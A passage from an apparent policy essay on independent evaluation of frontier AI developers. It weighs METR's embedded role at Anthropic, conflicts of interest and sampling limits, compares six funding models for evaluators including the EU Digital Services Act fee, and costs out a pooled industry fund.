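METR has published a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose the conflicts it cannot remove. Disclosure warns readers of a possible bias but does not remove it. A better defence of METR is that few people know enough about frontier models to do this work, and many of them know one another. That would justify keeping METR as an evaluator, but not keeping every employee on every assessment. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. This would be a small expense for an organisation that has just raised $71 million.

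The second complaint is about numbers. SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and Anthropic's in the thousands. How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. If they examine a randomly chosen share $s$ of a company's projects, and $k$ projects contain a particular kind of violation, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

A team of six that examines 2% of projects has an 87% chance of finding a violation that occurs in 100 of them, but only a 2% chance of finding one that occurs once. The team can therefore check whether a company routinely keeps its promises, provided its members choose the sample themselves and can recognise a violation. They would probably miss a single dangerous decision unless an employee reported it to them.

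SE Gyges also questions METR's funding. Tokens are the main product AI developers sell, so free tokens are valuable even if METR never turns them into cash. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI nonprofits, are investors in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic. METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof. METR bars donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, but investors who aren't employees can have a similar interest in those companies' success.

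Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR can do less about this objection than about the others. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have the government's authority and a bank cannot send them away. SE Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers. Anthropic would attract bad publicity if it expelled METR after a critical report. It could more easily become less helpful, by answering questions slowly or inviting the team to fewer meetings, and outsiders might never know. METR could make this harder by publishing how many requests Anthropic had refused or delayed.

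METR's November disagreement is some evidence against SE Gyges's expectation that METR would have to "play nice" to keep its access. But it was a mild test, because both sides considered the immediate danger low. A finding that could stop a company from selling a profitable product would be a much harder test.

### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator with excellent access and good intentions can still produce a weak result. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, discusses this problem and how to make the results of the new access useful. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights. Hugging Face is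 in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Solaiman also warned against testing a model without its scaffold, because a good scaffold can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Embedded evaluators can test the company's internal agents with the scaffolds that employees use, whereas outsiders have to build a scaffold and hope that it is as good.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed shows why repeating an assessment matters. According to Brinsa, the estimate reflects what most of the METR staff on the assessment judged likely. Expert judgement may be the best method when the evidence is this ambiguous, but readers cannot tell how much the result depends on which experts saw the evidence. Anthropic could give the same files to a second team, such as one from the UK AI Security Institute, and ask for its estimate before showing it METR's.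 If the two teams agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the result, and competitors would learn nothing more about Anthropic's methods.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Only embedded evaluators can examine a model before its release, or one that the company never releases. But a team of six cannot speak every language, know every profession or try every strange idea that occurs to thousands of outside researchers. Those researchers test the released model more widely, and others can repeat their tests.

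Embedded and outside evaluators can still compete. A developer with METR and Accenture working inside the company can more easily say that outsiders have checked its models, and may feel less need to answer a doctoral student's emails. Embedded organisations also recruit from the same few specialists as universities and smaller nonprofits, and can usually pay them more. Donors with a fixed budget for AI safety may prefer the organisation with the best access, which then uses the money to extend its lead.

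No direct evidence yet shows that any of this has reduced ordinary researchers' access. Anthropic still runs its credit programme for safety research. If it published the number of applicants, the number accepted and the value of their credits each year, outsiders could see whether support fell after October 2026. Steady or rising support would make it unlikely that embedded evaluation had displaced these credits, though a fall would not prove that it had.

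Insiders could also help outsiders directly. METR's team could check that researchers' accounts run the same model the public uses, and that Anthropic has fixed the flaws outsiders reported. The team could also publish a report on how the company treats other evaluators, much as an independent rapporteur did for the academics in Meta's 2020 election studies. That would cost Anthropic very little and give smaller groups someone to complain to.

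### Six ways to pay

Evaluators can get money or model use from developers, customers, donors, governments, an industry fund or a tax-like levy. Most combine several of these sources. METR, for example, has private donors, a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a small contract with the European AI Office and free tokens from developers.

| Source | Independence from developers | Scale | Durability |
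|---|---|---|---|
| Developer credits | Low, because the developer chooses who gets them | From $1,000 for a researcher to very large allowances for METR | Until they expire or the developer stops |
| Direct fees | Low to moderate, depending on how much the evaluator needs the client | Can cover staff as well as model use | Length of the contract |
| Philanthropy | Moderate to high, depending on donors' investments | $71 million in commitments to METR in six months | Usually a few years, often from few donors |
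| Government institutes | High, unless the government puts its AI industry first | As much as governments provide | Subject to budgets and elections |
| Pooled industry fund | Moderate, or high if members cannot choose the recipients | Could support dozens of groups | Until members leave |
| Levy | High if an independent body distributes the money | As much as the law allows | Until the law changes or a court overturns it |

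Some evaluators defend direct fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries, at least until better mechanisms develop. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and any separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but an evaluator with few clients will always have to consider that the developer could hire someone else next time.

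Fees can also support work for the public. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid projects for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. Before it agrees to a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. But it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses this and defends it as a way to have more money when its work matters most. An evaluator that tests individual companies would find such investments harder to justify.

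Philanthropic funding can grow quickly but depend on very few donors. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and another $22.7 million in October. Since 2022, it has provided about $48 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. These figures exclude contracts and small gifts. No other listed donor gives nearly enough to replace Coefficient Giving if its priorities change.

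Government funding makes evaluators independent of developers and donors, but it exposes them to politics. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may dislike a report that embarrasses one of them, and a new government can change an institute's priorities. Public money can go to nonprofits as well as to a government's own staff, as METR's funding shows. Anthropic intends to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The company has a clear interest in how governments do this, so they should get other proposals too.

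A pooled fund separates paying for evaluators from choosing them. Several developers would contribute under a fixed formula, and a board on which they had no votes would award the money. No single developer could then punish a critical group by cutting its grant. But the developers could still collectively let the fund run down, and one that refused to join would benefit from safer competitors without paying. A compulsory levy would solve both problems but needs legislation.

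### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Union already charges social media companies a levy of this kind. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission collects an annual fee from very large platforms and search engines to cover its estimated costs of supervising them, which includes checking that they give researchers access. The fees do not fund the national regulators that decide researchers' applications. Nor do they cover vetted researchers' computing or salaries, so researchers have to find that money themselves.

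The law also caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however large it is. This would be a serious defect in a levy on AI developers, which can have very large revenue and still lose money because computing is so expensive. OpenAI is now subject to the fee because ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine, but it would owe nothing after a loss-making year, whereas it would still owe a levy based on revenue.

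Court challenges can also disrupt a levy. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions against Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The annulment concerned procedure, so it does not suggest that charging companies for their supervision is unlawful. In banking, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which places examiners in large banks, also gets most of its money from mandatory fees on the banks it supervises.

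### A budget for a pooled fund

Suppose a fund supports $G$ research groups, each of which evaluates $R$ major model releases a year. An evaluation costs $c$, and each group also needs $s$ a year for security. If administration adds 10%, the annual budget is

$$B = 1.1 \times G \times (R \times c + s)$$

The example below assumes that 40 groups each evaluate five releases a year, which makes 200 evaluations. Forty groups would allow five groups for each of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice and 20 for other subjects, such as discrimination, children's safety and less widely spoken languages.

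| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | 40 | 40 |
| Releases each group tests in a year | 5 | 5 |
| Model use per evaluation | $55,000 | $400,000 |
| Staff per evaluation, at $150 an hour | $75,000 (500 hours) | $300,000 (2,000 hours) |
| Security per group per year | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Administration | 10% | 10% |
| **Total per year** | **$30.8 million** | **$165 million** |

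The low figure for model use is the price of 30,000 rollouts at HAL's average cost, and the high figure matches the credits METR reportedly used in its investigation at OpenAI. The staff hours equal about one and a half people working full-time for a year in each group in the low case, and about six in the high case. The security figures are guesses, ranging from part of an engineer's time to a full-time engineer with some equipment.

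The number of rollouts a group can afford depends on the test. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with a 90% discount on repeated text, the 100-step repair task from earlier sections would cost about $5.92 per rollout. In the low case, a group could afford about 9,300 rollouts per release and, if it saw no failures, rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 3,100. In the high case, it could afford about 67,600 and, again with no failures, rule out a rate above one in 22,500.

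If the fund's members had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, the fund would take 0.03% of it in the low case and 0.17% in the high case. A member with revenue of $10 billion would pay about $3 million a year in the low case and $16.5 million in the high case. If combined revenue were half as much, the percentages would double but still be small. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, more than the entire fund would need in the high case.

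Donors would find the fund much harder to support. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover the low case for a little over two years but the high case for about five months.

Members could contribute partly in credits for model use, which makes up $11 million of the low budget and $80 million of the high one at normal prices. Supplying it would probably cost them less than that. The credits would need to go to the fund, so that a developer could not choose which groups received them or cancel them after a bad result. Groups would still need cash for staff and security.

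The total cost rises in proportion to the number of groups and releases, but the price of model use is harder to predict. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was at least tripling each year. If the price of model use tripled and nothing else changed, the low case would rise to about $55 million the next year and the high case to about $341 million. A fund with a fixed budget would then have to support fewer groups or smaller tests. Contributions set as a share of revenue would grow with the industry, though perhaps not as fast as the cost of testing its models.
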